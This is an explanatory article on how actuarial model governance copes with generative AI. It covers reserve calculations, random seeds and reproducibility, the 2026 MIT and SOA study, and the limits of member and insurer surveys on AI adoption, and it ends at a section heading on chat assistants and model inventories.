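# The MIT and Society of Actuaries Study on AI Governance in Actuarial Work

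## What actuaries do and how their models are governed

Actuaries estimate the cost of uncertain future events, such as deaths, illnesses, car accidents and hurricanes, mainly for insurers and pension plans. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 30,200 actuarial jobs in the United States in 2023, 78% of them in finance and insurance. Actuaries use mathematical models, and over the decades insurers, professional bodies and regulators have developed rules for approving, testing and checking them. Most of these rules predate generative AI, which produces new text, code or images on request. In December 2026, the Society of Actuaries (2026) and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, released a study of AI in the profession. *Actuarial AI governance is lagging as adoption accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026) reported the study's finding that AI is putting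 the older rules under strain.

### Pricing, reserving and reporting

Most actuarial work falls under pricing, reserving or reporting. Pricing means setting a premium high enough to cover the likely claims and low enough to compete with other insurers. Reserving means estimating how much money to set aside for future claims. Insurers collect premiums before they pay claims, sometimes decades before, so a large part of the money they hold is needed for those claims. Reporting means explaining the results and their assumptions to people who will act on them.

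Those people include company executives, shareholders, clients and government officials. Pension actuaries must tell the federal government whether a plan will have enough money to pay promised benefits. Actuaries in state government may examine the rates insurers charge. State regulators also employ financial analysts to review life insurers' reserves. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the US state regulators' joint body, instructs them to bring in an actuary for the harder parts, such as an insurer's confidential actuarial memorandum. Policyholders rarely read any of this, though they can be harmed if a reserve is too small.

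Several professional bodies certify actuaries or set rules for their work. The Society of Actuaries (SOA) certifies actuaries in life insurance, health insurance, retirement benefits, investments and finance. It has two levels of certification, and the exams for the first can take up to seven years. The Casualty Actuarial Society certifies those who work on car, home and commercial insurance. The American Academy of Actuaries (2023), an association with more than 19,500 members, advises policymakers on financial risk and sets the qualifications that US actuaries need. The Actuarial Standards Board writes binding US standards, known as ASOPs, on the procedures an actuary should follow and what the actuary should disclose. *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56* covers modelling.

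### A reserve worked by hand

For example, an insurer might sell 1,000 identical one-year life policies, each paying $100,000 if the holder dies within the year. The actuary assumes that each holder has a 0.2% chance of dying and that the insurer earns 4% interest on the money it holds. For simplicity, the insurer receives all the premiums on the first day of the year and pays all the claims on the last.

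The actuary expects 1,000 × 0.002 = 2 deaths, which will cost $200,000. The insurer needs a little less than that on the first day, because the money earns interest in the meantime, so the actuary divides by 1.04:

1,000 × 0.002 × $100,000 / 1.04 = $192,308

That amount is the reserve, about $192 per policy. To set the price, the insurer starts with the same figure and adds its expenses, its profit and some margin for worse-than-expected results.

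This model is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same output. Every reviewer who enters the same four numbers should get $192,308. If a reviewer gets a different result, someone has made a mistake, and the reviewer can find it by checking the inputs and the formula. A real reserve calculation covers policies of many ages and terms and allows for customers who cancel, but a reviewer can check it in the same way.

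### Model risk and governance

A calculation can give the same figure every time and still be wrong. If the true chance of death is 0.3%, the insurer should have set aside $288,462 and is $96,154 short. Rerunning the formula won't reveal the shortfall, so someone has to compare the assumed death rate with actual deaths.

The same figure can also mislead when it is correct. The $192,308 is an average, so a manager who assumes it will almost certainly cover the claims has misread it. Three or more deaths would exhaust it, and under these assumptions that happens by chance alone in about one year out of three. The Actuarial Standards Board counts both failures as model risk, which it defines as the risk of harm from relying on a model that does not adequately represent its subject, or from misusing or misinterpreting the model.

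Model governance is the set of rules and roles an organisation uses to keep that risk down as it approves, tests, documents, monitors and eventually retires its models. In rough outline, someone with authority first approves the use of a model for a stated purpose. People then test it, ideally including someone who did not build it. A qualified actuary reviews the results and signs for them, and the insurer answers to its regulator. The signature matters because it makes a person accountable for the results. *Actuarial Judgment Elevated* (2026), an opinion piece in the SOA's magazine *The Actuary*, points out that a professional association can sanction an actuary but not an algorithm.

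Much of the day-to-day work is routine. A non-binding appendix to the Actuarial Standards Board's modelling standard lists typical controls, including limits on who may open or alter a model, a process for managing changes, documentation standards, secure back-ups and staff training. It also lists checking that a rerun reproduces the model's output, "if the model allows for such reproducibility". The Board adopted that wording in December 2019, so it presumably did not have AI chatbots in mind.

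### Random numbers that repeat

Some actuarial models involve chance, which might seem to rule out checking them by rerunning them. For decades actuaries mostly used deterministic models, which ignore random fluctuation, and varied the assumptions by hand to see roughly how much the results might change. Valdez (2011) argued in *Book Review*, a review of an international textbook on the subject, that growing complexity and uncertainty had made this approach inadequate. The alternative is a stochastic model, which simulates chance.

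An actuary can also simulate the claims on the same 1,000 policies. In each trial, the computer draws a number between 0 and 1 for each policyholder and records a death if the number is below 0.002. It then multiplies the number of deaths by $100,000 and divides by 1.04 to get the cost. After 1,000 trials, the actuary has a distribution of possible costs. In about 13.5% of trials, nobody dies and the claims cost nothing. In about 5%, at least five people die and the claims cost $480,769 or more.

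Now suppose the insurer wants enough money to cover the claims in 95% of trials. In theory, it needs enough for five deaths, or $480,769, because the chance of four or fewer is 94.75%, just below the target. But about four in ten runs of 1,000 trials will give a requirement of only four deaths, or $384,615. Two competent actuaries who each run 1,000 trials with different random numbers can therefore disagree by nearly $100,000.

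A reviewer can still check either actuary's figure exactly, because the computer's random numbers come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that appears random. The same seed always produces the same sequence. The statistics package Stata, for example, resets its seed to 123456789 every time it starts, so the first number from its basic random function is always 0.348871704556195. That is well above 0.002, so the first policyholder in the simulation above survives each time it is run in a newly started Stata. Lee and Loudenback treat control of the seed as a basic requirement in *Scenario Generation*, a chapter of a textbook on financial modelling, because without it nobody could replicate a simulation exactly for an auditor or a regulator.

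An actuary who wants to repeat a run exactly has to keep the generator, the code and the inputs as well as the seed. The programming language Julia, for example, switched its default generator at version 1.7, as Lee and Loudenback note, and an old seed starts a different sequence in a new generator. An exact repeat also doesn't prove that 1,000 trials were enough. To check that, Lee and Loudenback recommend running the model several times with different seeds to see whether the risk measures hold steady. In this example, the 95% figure would vary between four and five deaths, so the actuary would know to run more trials.

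US regulators go further and have the simulated futures supplied to insurers. Life insurers must test some of their reserves against many possible paths for interest rates and markets. For years they could use a free spreadsheet from the Academy and the SOA, which *Economic Scenario Generators, Part III* (Jain, Kerr and Zhang, 2021) describes as generating from 50 to 10,000 paths. The number of paths mattered because one common measure averages the worst 2% of outcomes, and an actuary who runs only 100 paths is averaging two of them. An insurer that ran fewer than 10,000 had to show that its smaller set was extreme enough at both ends. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Economic Scenario Generators* page also archives fixed sets of 1,000 and 10,000 interest-rate paths, which any actuary can download.

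For 2026, the regulators replaced the spreadsheet with a version of a commercial generator from Conning, an investment and software firm. Insurers can download the prescribed paths from Conning's *Scenario Files* page. The paths are randomly generated, but once saved in a file they are as fixed as a table of death rates, so two insurers that load the same file use the same simulated futures.

These files also go through a governance process before each monthly release, which Conning's staff describe in the *Everything GOES Episode 8 transcript*. Conning reviews the output and publishes a validation report. The NAIC produces its own statistics and confirms that it is satisfied. Conning then posts the files and tests that the downloads work before the NAIC announces that they are ready. The NAIC's *GOES Model Governance Framework* also covers ancillary tools, such as the one that selects a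 smaller set of scenarios, and requires documentation and access controls.

For governance, it is more useful to classify actuarial work by whether it is reproducible than by whether it is deterministic or random. The hand-worked reserve involves no randomness and the simulation involves a great deal, yet another actuary can rerun either and get the same result to the dollar. A simulation is not reproducible in this sense if nobody kept its seed, although a statistician can still calculate how far a second run is likely to differ from the first.

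### What generative AI adds

A reserve model does one job, which is to calculate a sum of money from death rates, benefits and an interest rate. A large language model (LLM) is a general-purpose tool. It is the kind of generative AI that writes text and code by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) after another. The actuary types a request in ordinary language and gets back a memo, a program or a summary of a new regulation.

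Carlin and Mathys (2024), in *A Primer on Generative AI for Actuaries*, a guide for the SOA's research institute, tried several such requests on GPT-4, an OpenAI model now well out of date. When asked for a reserving model for term life insurance (cover for a fixed number of years), GPT-4 wrote a reasonable but heavily simplified one, like those in exam study materials. It also summarised the difference between the code of a term life model and that of a second version with disability cover added. It could write technical documentation for a model too, though the level of detail depended heavily on the wording of the request. One actuarial software company had already automated its documentation. Its AI regularly scanned its models' function library, rewrote the documentation and listed the changes, and an analyst then focused on those changes before signing off.

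Governance depends on documentation, code and change summaries, so the tool affects it at several points, including some where nobody would think of the tool as a model. The tool also brings back a reproducibility problem that storing the seed solved for simulations. Carlin and Mathys warned that generative models can return very different outputs over time from the same inputs, and that this drift, as they called it, is a poor fit for processes that need stable, reproducible results. *Generative AI and Actuarial Work* (2025), published in the SOA's magazine The Actuary, repeated the warning.

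Suppose that an actuary asks an LLM twice for a program to calculate the reserve for the 1,000 policies, without specifying when the insurer pays its claims. The first program assumes that the insurer pays at the end of the year and returns $192,308. The second assumes that deaths fall, on average, in the middle of the year, so it discounts for only six months and returns $196,116. Both assumptions are defensible. Once saved, each program is an ordinary deterministic model that returns the same figure every time it runs. Rerunning a saved program therefore will not reveal the discrepancy, because the variation arose earlier, when the LLM filled a gap in the request. A reviewer has to read the code and judge whether the timing assumption suits these policies.

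Free text has no figure to compare between runs. Two sound memos on the same reserve can differ in every sentence, while a change to a single clause can alter a memo's meaning. An actuary who rewrote last year's report from scratch would also choose different words, and the profession has never controlled prose by reproducing it. It has relied on an author who did the analysis and can answer questions about it. An LLM's draft has no such author, so an actuary has to do enough of the checking to answer for it.

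## What the MIT and SOA study did and found

The SOA's research institute and MIT FutureTech released their study on 1 December 2026. The SOA announced it as the first report from the Foresight Project and described its subject as AI and the future of the actuarial profession, which is much broader than governance. Rosanes's trade press summary the next day focused on governance. It called the research exploratory and reported that governance frameworks built for deterministic models are straining under the outputs of generative AI. Its headline made the stronger claim that governance is lagging as adoption accelerates.

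The summaries in the announcement and the article omit the study's method, number of participants, fieldwork dates, recommendations and limitations. Readers therefore cannot use them to check the design or tell whether the finding rests on a dozen interviews or much more evidence. They can still ask whether the finding is plausible, who had reached it before and how independent those people were of each other.

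### The sponsor and the researchers

In *Leading Through Change*, his farewell article as the SOA's chief executive, Greg Heidrich wrote that the SOA was using its innovation fund to partner with MIT. He said the partnership covered how actuaries are adopting AI tools, what risks are emerging and how to mitigate them, and how AI will affect the supply of and demand for actuaries. He did not name FutureTech or the Foresight Project, but the partner and the subject match, so this is very probably the same work.

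Governance belongs under the second of those subjects. The third may matter at least as much to the SOA, which trains and examines new actuaries. Heidrich noted that fewer students in the United States and Canada were studying actuarial science, and he expected AI to change the demand for entry-level staff. A "first" report implies later ones, and the job market is an obvious topic for them, though Heidrich's list was not a publishing plan.

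MIT FutureTech studies algorithmic progress and AI's effects on jobs and productivity. One of its annual conferences was titled "How Fast will AI Automation Happen?" This is a good background for studying adoption and employment, but the governance of actuarial models is more specialised. Researchers from outside the profession would need actuaries to tell them how the controls work in practice, so their choice of actuaries matters a great deal.

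In 2025, the SOA Research Institute also issued a call for university research proposals on managing AI risk and on the next generation of AI tools. It offered to fund up to three projects at each chosen university over 24 months. An SOA group would oversee the work and give feedback. The SOA planned to hold the copyright, and researchers had to agree to help promote the results. The call does not mention MIT, and the SOA may have recruited FutureTech separately. If FutureTech worked on similar terms, the SOA had a chance to comment before publication, as sponsors of commissioned research often do.

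It is unclear which result the sponsor would have preferred. Dale Hall, who runs the research institute, has argued that monitoring AI is an opportunity for actuaries because they already know how to validate models. A finding that AI governance needs work would support his argument, but it would also be a criticism of the controls that actuaries operate, which a professional body might be reluctant to publish.

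### What "straining" could mean

The finding's distinction is slightly odd if taken literally, because the older controls also work for stochastic models as long as the random seed is saved.

Several problems would count as strain. A control can stop working, as when a reviewer repeats a request and gets a different memo. It can also work but take too long. If an LLM drafts 20 memos in the time an actuary once needed for one, somebody has to read all 20. Or the control may never start, because nobody entered the chatbot in the list of models. An insurer would need a new kind of test for the first problem, more reviewers or fewer memos for the second, and a better inventory for the third. It can't tell which of these it needs from a finding that governance is straining.

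Hall described related problems in the July 2026 AI bulletin of the SOA Research Institute (2026). He was reviewing a report from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, on how organisations monitor AI systems once they are in use. NIST found no standard methods or metrics for this, and organisations often struggled to decide what to measure. Human checking was useful but hard to scale up, as with the 20 memos. A company that buys its AI from a vendor may also lack access to the data and components it needs to understand the system's performance. Who should do the monitoring, and how often, also remained open.

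NIST's report covers AI in general, so it cannot establish that any insurer's actuarial controls are failing. It is useful here because it came from outside the actuarial profession, though not entirely, since the SOA's institute has taken part in NIST's AI consortium since early 2024. If organisations in general lack agreed ways to monitor AI, actuarial departments probably lack them too.

In the same bulletin, the SOA's president, Dave Dillon, listed questions that executives, clients and regulators might soon routinely ask actuaries: whether and how a piece of work used AI, what data went into it, how the actuary validated the output, and what human review took place. Dillon expected organisations without answers to face delays, distrust or more oversight. A researcher could also use his list as a rough test of whether governance is lagging, by counting the insurers whose actuaries use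 an LLM every day but who cannot answer those questions.

### An older claim

The SOA's speakers and staff had been making much the same point for a year. In December 2025, the SOA held a seminar on AI in Toronto, which the SOA Research Institute (2026) summarised in its January bulletin. In one session, three actuaries argued that traditional model risk management, with its inventories, ratings and validation, suits static tools. They thought generative AI behaves more like an employee and suggested governing it that way, with hiring criteria, supervision and continuing monitoring. In another session, on taking a generative AI tool from concept to production, speakers raised the question of who is accountable for non-deterministic outputs.

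The comparison with staff has limits, because an employee can explain a decision and lose a job over it. But the diagnosis behind the comparison is close to the one Rosanes reported a year later. Ben Marshall, one of the three presenters, is the SOA's regional director for the Americas and wrote the summary of the seminar.

Hall made the point himself in the March 2026 bulletin of the SOA Research Institute (2026). He had 16 AI projects in progress, and several of them examined what good governance looks like when outputs vary with the prompt and traditional validation methods "don't always map cleanly". He also mentioned partnerships with several universities. Carlin and Mathys had warned about drift two years earlier.

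The Foresight Project's governance finding hardly surprised its sponsor. It could still be valuable, because a study can supply cases and reasons for a claim that people had mostly just asserted. But an actuary who told the researchers in 2026 that governance frameworks suit static models might have been describing a problem at work or repeating a point heard at an SOA seminar. Only a specific account of what went wrong, and with which control, would show the difference.

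### What an exploratory study can show

Researchers do exploratory work to learn which problems exist and why they arise, often before they know enough to write a good questionnaire. They may use interviews, workshops, documents or a small survey, so we can't tell from the word "exploratory" which of these the MIT researchers used.

Such a study can be small and still find most of the common problems. Suppose that one insurer in five has a particular problem, and that researchers speak to 13 insurers picked at random. They have about a 94.5% chance (1 − 0.8¹³) of coming across the problem, and a good account from a single participant may be enough to explain how it arose. A small study is more likely to miss rare problems, which can also be expensive. If only one insurer in a hundred has the problem, the same researchers will miss it about 88% of the time.

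Thirteen insurers are far too few to measure how common a problem is. If ten of them reported it, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true shares that fit the result) would run from about 46% to 95% of all insurers. This calculation assumes the insurers were selected at random. Researchers who invite people they know or rely on volunteers cannot calculate a meaningful interval.

The headline's claim about lagging is harder to support than the claim about strain, because it concerns speed. One survey can show how many actuaries use AI, and a second can show that the number has risen, but it takes a third to show that the rise is getting faster. About 80% of respondents to the SOA's summer 2025 member survey used AI, according to Ingram in *AI Meets AW (Actuarial Wisdom)*, and by March 2026 the SOA was inviting responses to a second survey. Those two surveys could show that use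 grew among respondents, but not that the growth was accelerating.

Measuring the lag would also require comparable data on governance over time, such as the share of AI uses that someone had approved, validated and assigned to a named reviewer. Participants in an exploratory study can give only their impression of whether the rules at their own company have kept up, though that impression is useful and may well be right.

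### The SOA's earlier panels

The Society of Actuaries (SOA) often studies AI by gathering experts and writing up what they say. Its *Actuarial Innovation & Technology Research Reports* page lists seven such reports between April 2025 and July 2026. Two are useful comparisons for the MIT study because they deal with actuarial work in general.

On 21 March 2025, the SOA Research Institute (2025) brought together 13 people for two hours to discuss generative AI. Four worked for insurers or reinsurers (companies that insure insurers), three for technology vendors and six for consultancies. To encourage candour, the report did not attribute comments. On governance, the report put data privacy and security first, because insurers hold sensitive information, and called for compliance with regulations, ethical standards and careful planning across departments. These concerns overlap only a little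 with the MIT finding. An insurer has to protect a customer's medical records whether an actuary puts them into a spreadsheet or a chatbot, and older access controls were written for that kind of risk.

The second panel focused more on advice. *Actuarial Mindsets for Leading in the AI Era* (Poon Affat, 2026) drew on experts from universities, insurers, reinsurers, brokers and risk consultancies. It recommends curiosity, disciplined thinking, clear framing of problems and responsible use of AI that respects professional obligations. One section is headed "Human-in-the-Loop Governance as a Core Principle", meaning that a person should stay involved in what the AI does. Most actuaries would probably agree with this principle, but it isn't evidence of what companies actually do, since a company could endorse it while its staff approved AI drafts without reading them.

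The two panels and the MIT study therefore agree that generative AI needs governance and that people must remain responsible for it. The Toronto speakers and Hall come much closer than the March 2025 roundtable to the MIT finding that the strain comes from frameworks built for deterministic models.

### Whether selection could explain the agreement

Some of the agreement could easily come from how participants were chosen. Suppose 20% of actuaries believe governance is falling behind, and each of them is four times as likely as any other actuary to end up on a panel, perhaps because people who worry about governance also write and speak about it. They would then make up half of the panel on average. This can happen without anyone intending it, because an organiser who looks for people with something to say about AI governance will tend to find people who think it is a problem.

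Most members of the SOA's April 2023 roundtable on actuarial technology, the fourth in a series, had taken part in earlier ones. According to the page listing the Society of Actuaries reports, the same was true of the third roundtable, in August 2022. Inviting the same people back helps track how opinions change, but four panels with largely the same members provide much less evidence than four independent ones.

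Some of the people involved in the AI work overlap too. Joe Alaimo wrote both the report on the March 2025 roundtable and the SOA Research Institute's *SOA Member AI Survey* (2025). Ronald Poon Affat, who wrote up the January 2026 panel, sat on the survey's oversight group with Hall. Dave Ingram was a member of the January panel, gave the closing talk in Toronto and wrote about the survey for the SOA's magazine. This overlap is normal in a specialised field, and these people may well be the best informed. But when the same view appears in a panel report, a seminar and a magazine article, it may come from a single source.

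The SOA's panel write-ups can add to the impression of agreement. For a November 2025 panel on health insurance, whose members included a doctor and a data scientist from a regulatory organisation, the SOA Research Institute (2026) published an anonymised "balanced synthesis of viewpoints rather than individual opinions". Participants can speak more freely when they are anonymous, but readers cannot tell how many held a view or who disagreed. People in a group also influence each other. Two hours shared among 13 people is about nine minutes each, and agreeing with the last speaker takes less time than arguing.

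The acknowledgements credit Poon Affat's panelists with reviewing and editing the report. Their review should catch misquotations, but it also gives them a say in how the report presents their views. The credit may be boilerplate, since the SOA thanked the survey's oversight group in almost the same words.

Nine of the 13 people at the March 2025 roundtable worked for vendors or consultancies, and only four could describe an insurer's or reinsurer's controls from the inside. Consultants see many clients, so they may know more companies than an insurer's own actuary does. But consultants may also sell advice on governance, and vendors have an interest in telling insurers that adoption is moving fast.

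How participants were selected matters less for the claim that the older controls fit generative AI badly, because anyone can send an LLM the same request twice and compare the answers. But estimates of how many insurers have had trouble as a result, and whether they are falling further behind, depend heavily on whom the researchers asked. The Toronto speakers sorted companies by their stage of AI adoption, from "Rejecting" to "Optimizing". Researchers who recruited mostly from the optimising end would hear a great deal about strain, because those companies use AI the most, but they might also find the companies with the best controls, so the bias could run in either direction.

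## How far actuaries have adopted generative AI

Most actuaries who answer surveys about AI say they spend some time on it. The claim in Rosanes's headline that adoption is accelerating is much harder to support. The SOA appears to have published only one survey of its members' use of AI, from the summer of 2025, and the 2026 insurer surveys mostly cover whole companies, not their actuaries.

### The SOA's member survey

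The SOA Research Institute sent a questionnaire to members worldwide and received 518 responses, but did not give a response rate. One question was how much time respondents spent each week "learning about and/or using" AI or machine learning tools in their actuarial work.

| Time per week | Up to 10 years' experience | Over 10 years' experience | All respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 18% | 19% |
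| Under 5 hours | 57% | 63% | 63% |
| 5 to 10 hours | 11% | 13% | 13% |
| 11 to 20 hours | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Over 20 hours | 1% | 1% | 2% |

The last column combines the SOA's published percentages for these two groups with those for the roughly 69 people who did not state their experience. About 80% of respondents spent some time on AI, but only about 20% spent five hours or more a week. In the January bulletin of the Society of Actuaries Research Institute (2026), Alaimo, who wrote the survey report, described engagement as lower than expected.

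The 80% is best read as an upper limit on how many respondents used generative AI at work. An actuary who had only watched one webinar would count towards it, as would one who had built machine learning models for years but never used a chatbot. When the SOA asked these respondents how they spent their time with AI, about seven wrote in that they avoided it or did not use it. When asked about benefits, 25 wrote that they saw none or weren't using AI.

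Respondents who used AI mostly used it for language tasks. Among those with over ten years' experience, 60% used it to learn or brainstorm and 54% to write or interpret documents. About 80% of them said it saved time, though the SOA did not ask whether they had counted the time spent checking the output. Only 19% said it improved accuracy.

Alaimo was surprised that senior actuaries were slightly more likely than junior ones to use AI. The difference may be due to chance, because only about 75 respondents had ten years' experience or less. A gap as large as 27% against 18% would appear roughly one time in ten even if the two groups were equally likely to use AI. A more reliable difference is in code generation, which 48% of early-career users reported, compared with 29% of experienced users. This difference also matters more for governance, because code can end up inside a model.

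The SOA also asked users what was holding back broader adoption at their organisations. More than half cited regulatory and compliance risks. Half of the experienced users cited skill gaps, while nearly half of the early-career users cited an unclear return on investment. Fewer than one in ten users said there were no barriers. The users who cited compliance thought that rules, or the fear of breaking them, were slowing adoption, which fits poorly with the idea that adoption is running ahead of governance.

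Non-users most often said that AI was not relevant to their work or that they worried about data quality and privacy. Some objected on moral grounds, and a few of those called AI "pure evil".

### What the survey reveals about employers' policies

The SOA asked respondents where they got information for AI risk management and governance, but not whether their employers had a written policy on AI. The choices were regulatory requirements, industry research, peer discussion, "wait & see" and "other", so anyone who relied on an employer's policy had to write that in. About nine people did. The SOA Research Institute inferred from these write-ins that many organisations were already putting formal governance in place, but so few answers are weak evidence for that.

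"Wait & see" was the most common answer among early-career actuaries, at 49%, and 37% of experienced actuaries chose it. Respondents could pick several answers, so some who chose it were presumably also reading the regulations. About a third of respondents said their employer gave no formal support for learning about AI, and fewer than 30% had formal training. Around five people wrote in that their employer blocked or discouraged AI. These answers don't show how many employers had rules on AI, because a company can have a strict policy and no training, or the reverse.

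### Who answered

The respondents were mostly senior and mostly North American. Of those who stated their experience, 54% had more than 20 years. About 44% of respondents worked for insurance carriers and 24% for consultancies. Early-career users were more likely to generate code, but the sample included few of them, so it probably understates how much code actuaries generate with AI.

Members chose whether to answer, so the true share of AI users could differ from the reported 80% by more than the margin of error of about three percentage points for a random sample of 518 members who all replied. The true share would be about 67% if AI users were twice as likely to respond as non-users, and about 89% if non-users were twice as likely. The higher figure is plausible because people who dislike AI also had a reason to reply. Of the 99 people who added a comment on AI's role in actuarial practice,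 21% were strongly opposed to it. More than a fifth of the reasons that non-users wrote in were that they had retired or that the question did not apply to them, and including these people also lowers the reported figure. The SOA called the responses representative, but readers can't check this without a response rate.

### Looking for a trend

The SOA plans to repeat the survey once or twice a year, according to the SOA Research Institute's survey page. The institute advertised the second edition with a link in its March 2026 AI bulletin, but the list of selected AI research in its July bulletin did not include any results.

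When the results appear, they may be hard to compare with those from the first survey. People who read an AI bulletin are probably keener on AI than the average member, so if many respondents came through that link, the share of AI users could rise even if use across the profession hasn't changed. The SOA could address this by reporting how each respondent was recruited or, better, by asking some of the same people again. Another professional body, the Conference of Consulting Actuaries (CCA), also surveyed its members in 2025. Speakers discussed the results at its conference session *Actuaries and AI* (2025), but the session's public description gives no figures.

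AI use has risen among UK pension firms surveyed by the Society of Pension Professionals, whose members include actuaries, administrators, lawyers and trustees. In 2025, 87% of respondents' firms used AI (Actuarial Post, *Survey confirms widespread pensions industry take up of AI*). A year later the figure was 100% (Actuarial Post, *AI usage is now universal across the pensions industry*, 2026). AI use has also grown among workers in general. Ingram cites a Gallup poll in which 45% of employed people said in late 2025 that they used AI for work, up from around 30% a year earlier.

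Adoption by actuaries has very probably grown too, but each of these comparisons has only two data points, and it takes at least three to show acceleration. The pensions survey can no longer show it on this measure because the share has already reached 100%. Any further growth has to come from firms using AI more extensively. There was plenty of room for that in the 2025 edition, where 77% of respondents said their firms used AI in only 1% to 5% of their services.

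How heavily actuaries use AI is harder to measure than how many use it. A speaker at the Society of Actuaries' Toronto seminar said that AI generated around 30% of code as of November 2025, with wide variation between teams and tasks, according to the SOA Research Institute's bulletin. The bulletin gives no source for the figure, and it is unclear whether it refers to actuaries' code or to everyone's. An annual figure of this kind for actuarial departments would measure acceleration better than another count of people who have tried a chatbot.

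### What insurers report about themselves

Several organisations surveyed insurers in 2026, and many of them sell to insurers. Their figures vary widely depending on the question asked. PropertyCasualty360 (2026) reported that 71% of executives called AI their top priority in an International Insurance Society survey with nearly 20,000 respondents. That figure measures priorities rather than use, and 17% of the executives said their firms were unprepared for AI.

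Adoption figures are much lower for specific uses. Earnix, a software vendor, surveyed 400 insurance executives worldwide and found that 23% of insurers used AI to process claims and 18% to issue policies. The gap between ambition and use is even wider for agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In an index from Sapiens, another software vendor, 87% of insurers prioritised it and 16% had adopted it, according to Beinsure's *Sapiens Insurance AI Maturity Index* (2026). Vendors have an interest in finding that insurers want something they don't yet have, but the low adoption figures are plausible given insurers' budgets. At a technology forum for insurance leaders run by the research firm Datos Insights (2026), 70% of carriers had spent less than $500,000 on AI in the past year, and only 8% thought they were ahead.

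BlackRock's *Different by Design* (2026) is the most useful of these surveys for judging the others. BlackRock, an asset manager that works for insurers, surveyed 463 insurance investment professionals in 31 countries. Among top executives, 73% said their company had at least one scaled AI use case, meaning roughly one that had gone beyond a trial, compared with 51% of the other respondents. A 22-point gap in a sample of this size is unlikely to be due to chance, unless one of the groups was tiny.

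The trade press took the gap as a difference in perception, as in Insurance Business' *Insurance C-suites see far more AI progress than senior managers do* (2026). Executives may exaggerate, perhaps because they have already told shareholders about their AI plans. But they may also know about claims systems that investment managers have never seen. BlackRock found adoption most advanced in underwriting, claims and compliance, which are not investment work. BlackRock also compared executives with other respondents in general, so some of the gap could reflect differences between their companies.

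A company's reported adoption depends heavily on who answers the survey. Using BlackRock's percentages, reported adoption would be about 58% if top executives made up 30% of the sample. If they made up 60% the next year, it would rise to about 64%, even if no insurer had done anything new. The UK pensions figures have the same weakness, because some of the rise from 87% to 100% may come from respondents finding out what their colleagues were already doing. The SOA's survey is better in this respect because it asked actuaries about their own time.

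Respondents may also adjust their answers to suit whoever is asking. AM Best (2026), which rates insurers' financial strength, surveyed the insurers it rates about their adoption of AI. An insurer might not want to tell its rating agency that it is behind on AI or using AI without controls.

### Trying a tool and relying on it

The surveys barely distinguish between different uses of AI. An actuary who asks a chatbot to explain a new regulation counts as a user, and so does one who has it write part of the program that calculates a reserve and then signs the opinion on that reserve.

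Ingram sorts users into "lanes" based on his own experience. In the first, people treat AI as a conversational search engine. In the second, they use it to draft emails and summarise long documents. Most of the activities in the SOA survey would fit in those two lanes. An actuary who knows the document has a good chance of noticing if a summary leaves out something important.

The time actuaries spend using AI is a poor measure of how much they rely on it. An actuary could spend ten hours a week on AI-drafted emails without putting any reserve at risk, but accepting one AI-written line of code in five minutes could change a liability by millions. It would be better to ask respondents whether AI contributed to any work they signed in the past year, and if so, to which part.

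Insurers seem more willing to use AI for repeatable work than to trust general-purpose AI with high-consequence decisions. A 2026 Intelligent Insurer article is titled *Only 6% of insurers trust general-purpose AI for high-consequence decisions*. Beinsure's *83% of insurers back AI for repeatable work, 75% demand controls* (2026) reports research by the consultancy ISG for a vendor, mea Platform. It found that 83% of insurers supported AI for repeatable work, while 75% wanted insurance-specific or governed models. The 75% figure combines insurers that wanted better controls with those that wanted a specialised product.

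The tools can already do much more than draft emails. In July 2026, the SOA Research Institute highlighted an essay by Mark Spong in which an AI agent carried out an experience study, a comparison of actual deaths with expected ones. Under Spong's supervision, the agent explored the data, wrote and ran the code, tested hypotheses and drafted the report. This was a proof of concept, so it doesn't show how many insurers work this way. If even a few begin to, governance will matter much more, even though the share of actuaries who use AI will hardly change.

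### How to measure a governance lag

People often claim that AI governance is behind adoption but rarely specify how they measure the gap. Recamara (2026), in *AI governance isn't keeping pace with AI adoption, AXA XL warns*, reported that nearly nine in ten organisations of all kinds use AI in at least one business function and that most lack governance to match. Matching governance could mean anything from a one-page policy to a full programme of testing.

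Whether governance appears to be catching up with AI use can depend on the measure. Suppose an actuarial department goes from 40 AI uses to 80 in a year, and the number that someone has validated goes from 10 to 30. Validated uses have tripled while total uses have doubled, but the number of unvalidated uses has also risen, from 30 to 50.

Few figures track governance over time, but one of them suggests it is catching up. Blockport's *Insurers shift AI spending to underwriting and risk selection* reports that nearly 40% of the 30 large insurers in the 2026 Evident AI Index had a senior leader responsible for AI, and that most of those leaders were appointed in the previous 12 months. If those were new posts, fewer than 20% of the insurers had such a leader a year earlier, so the share at least doubled. The number of AI specialists at the same insurers grew by 32%. However, an AI leader's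 job may be to promote AI rather than restrain it, and appointing one doesn't mean an insurer has working controls.

Three more direct measures would be the share of AI users with no written policy, the share of AI uses listed in the company's inventory, and the delay between first use and first validation. No published survey of actuaries appears to have collected any of them.

The policy measure would be the easiest to collect, because the SOA could add one question to its next survey. The question could include "don't know" as an option, since an actuary who doesn't know whether a policy exists can hardly be following it. But a vague policy would count as much as a good one.

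Measuring the inventory's coverage requires counting the AI uses missing from it, including unapproved ones. One way is to ask staff confidentially what they use AI for and check how many of those uses are listed. If staff name 30 uses and 12 are listed, the inventory covers about 40%. The true coverage is probably lower, because people who didn't mention a tool when the inventory was compiled may not mention it in the survey either.

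The delay before validation is the measure closest to the ordinary meaning of "lagging", but it is easy to miscalculate. Suppose a department starts ten AI uses on 1 January and by the end of the year has validated four of them, each after two months. The average delay among validated uses is two months, but that average leaves out the other six, which have gone a full year without validation. Actuaries know this problem well from estimating lifespans when most policyholders are still alive. The same methods would work here if someone had recorded when each use began.

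Even a long delay doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. In the SOA Research Institute's July bulletin, Dillon recommended that organisations measure error rates, rework, turnaround time and stakeholders' trust, not just usage. An insurer that tracked errors in both AI-assisted and other work could find out whether its unvalidated uses were causing more mistakes, and validate the most error-prone uses first.

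## Deciding which uses of AI to allow

An insurer can validate only the uses of AI it knows about. Governance frameworks like those Rosanes described usually start with a model inventory, which lists each of the company's models with its owner and purpose. The insurer ranks each model by risk, and someone with authority approves it before staff rely on it.

### Why a chat assistant doesn't fit the list

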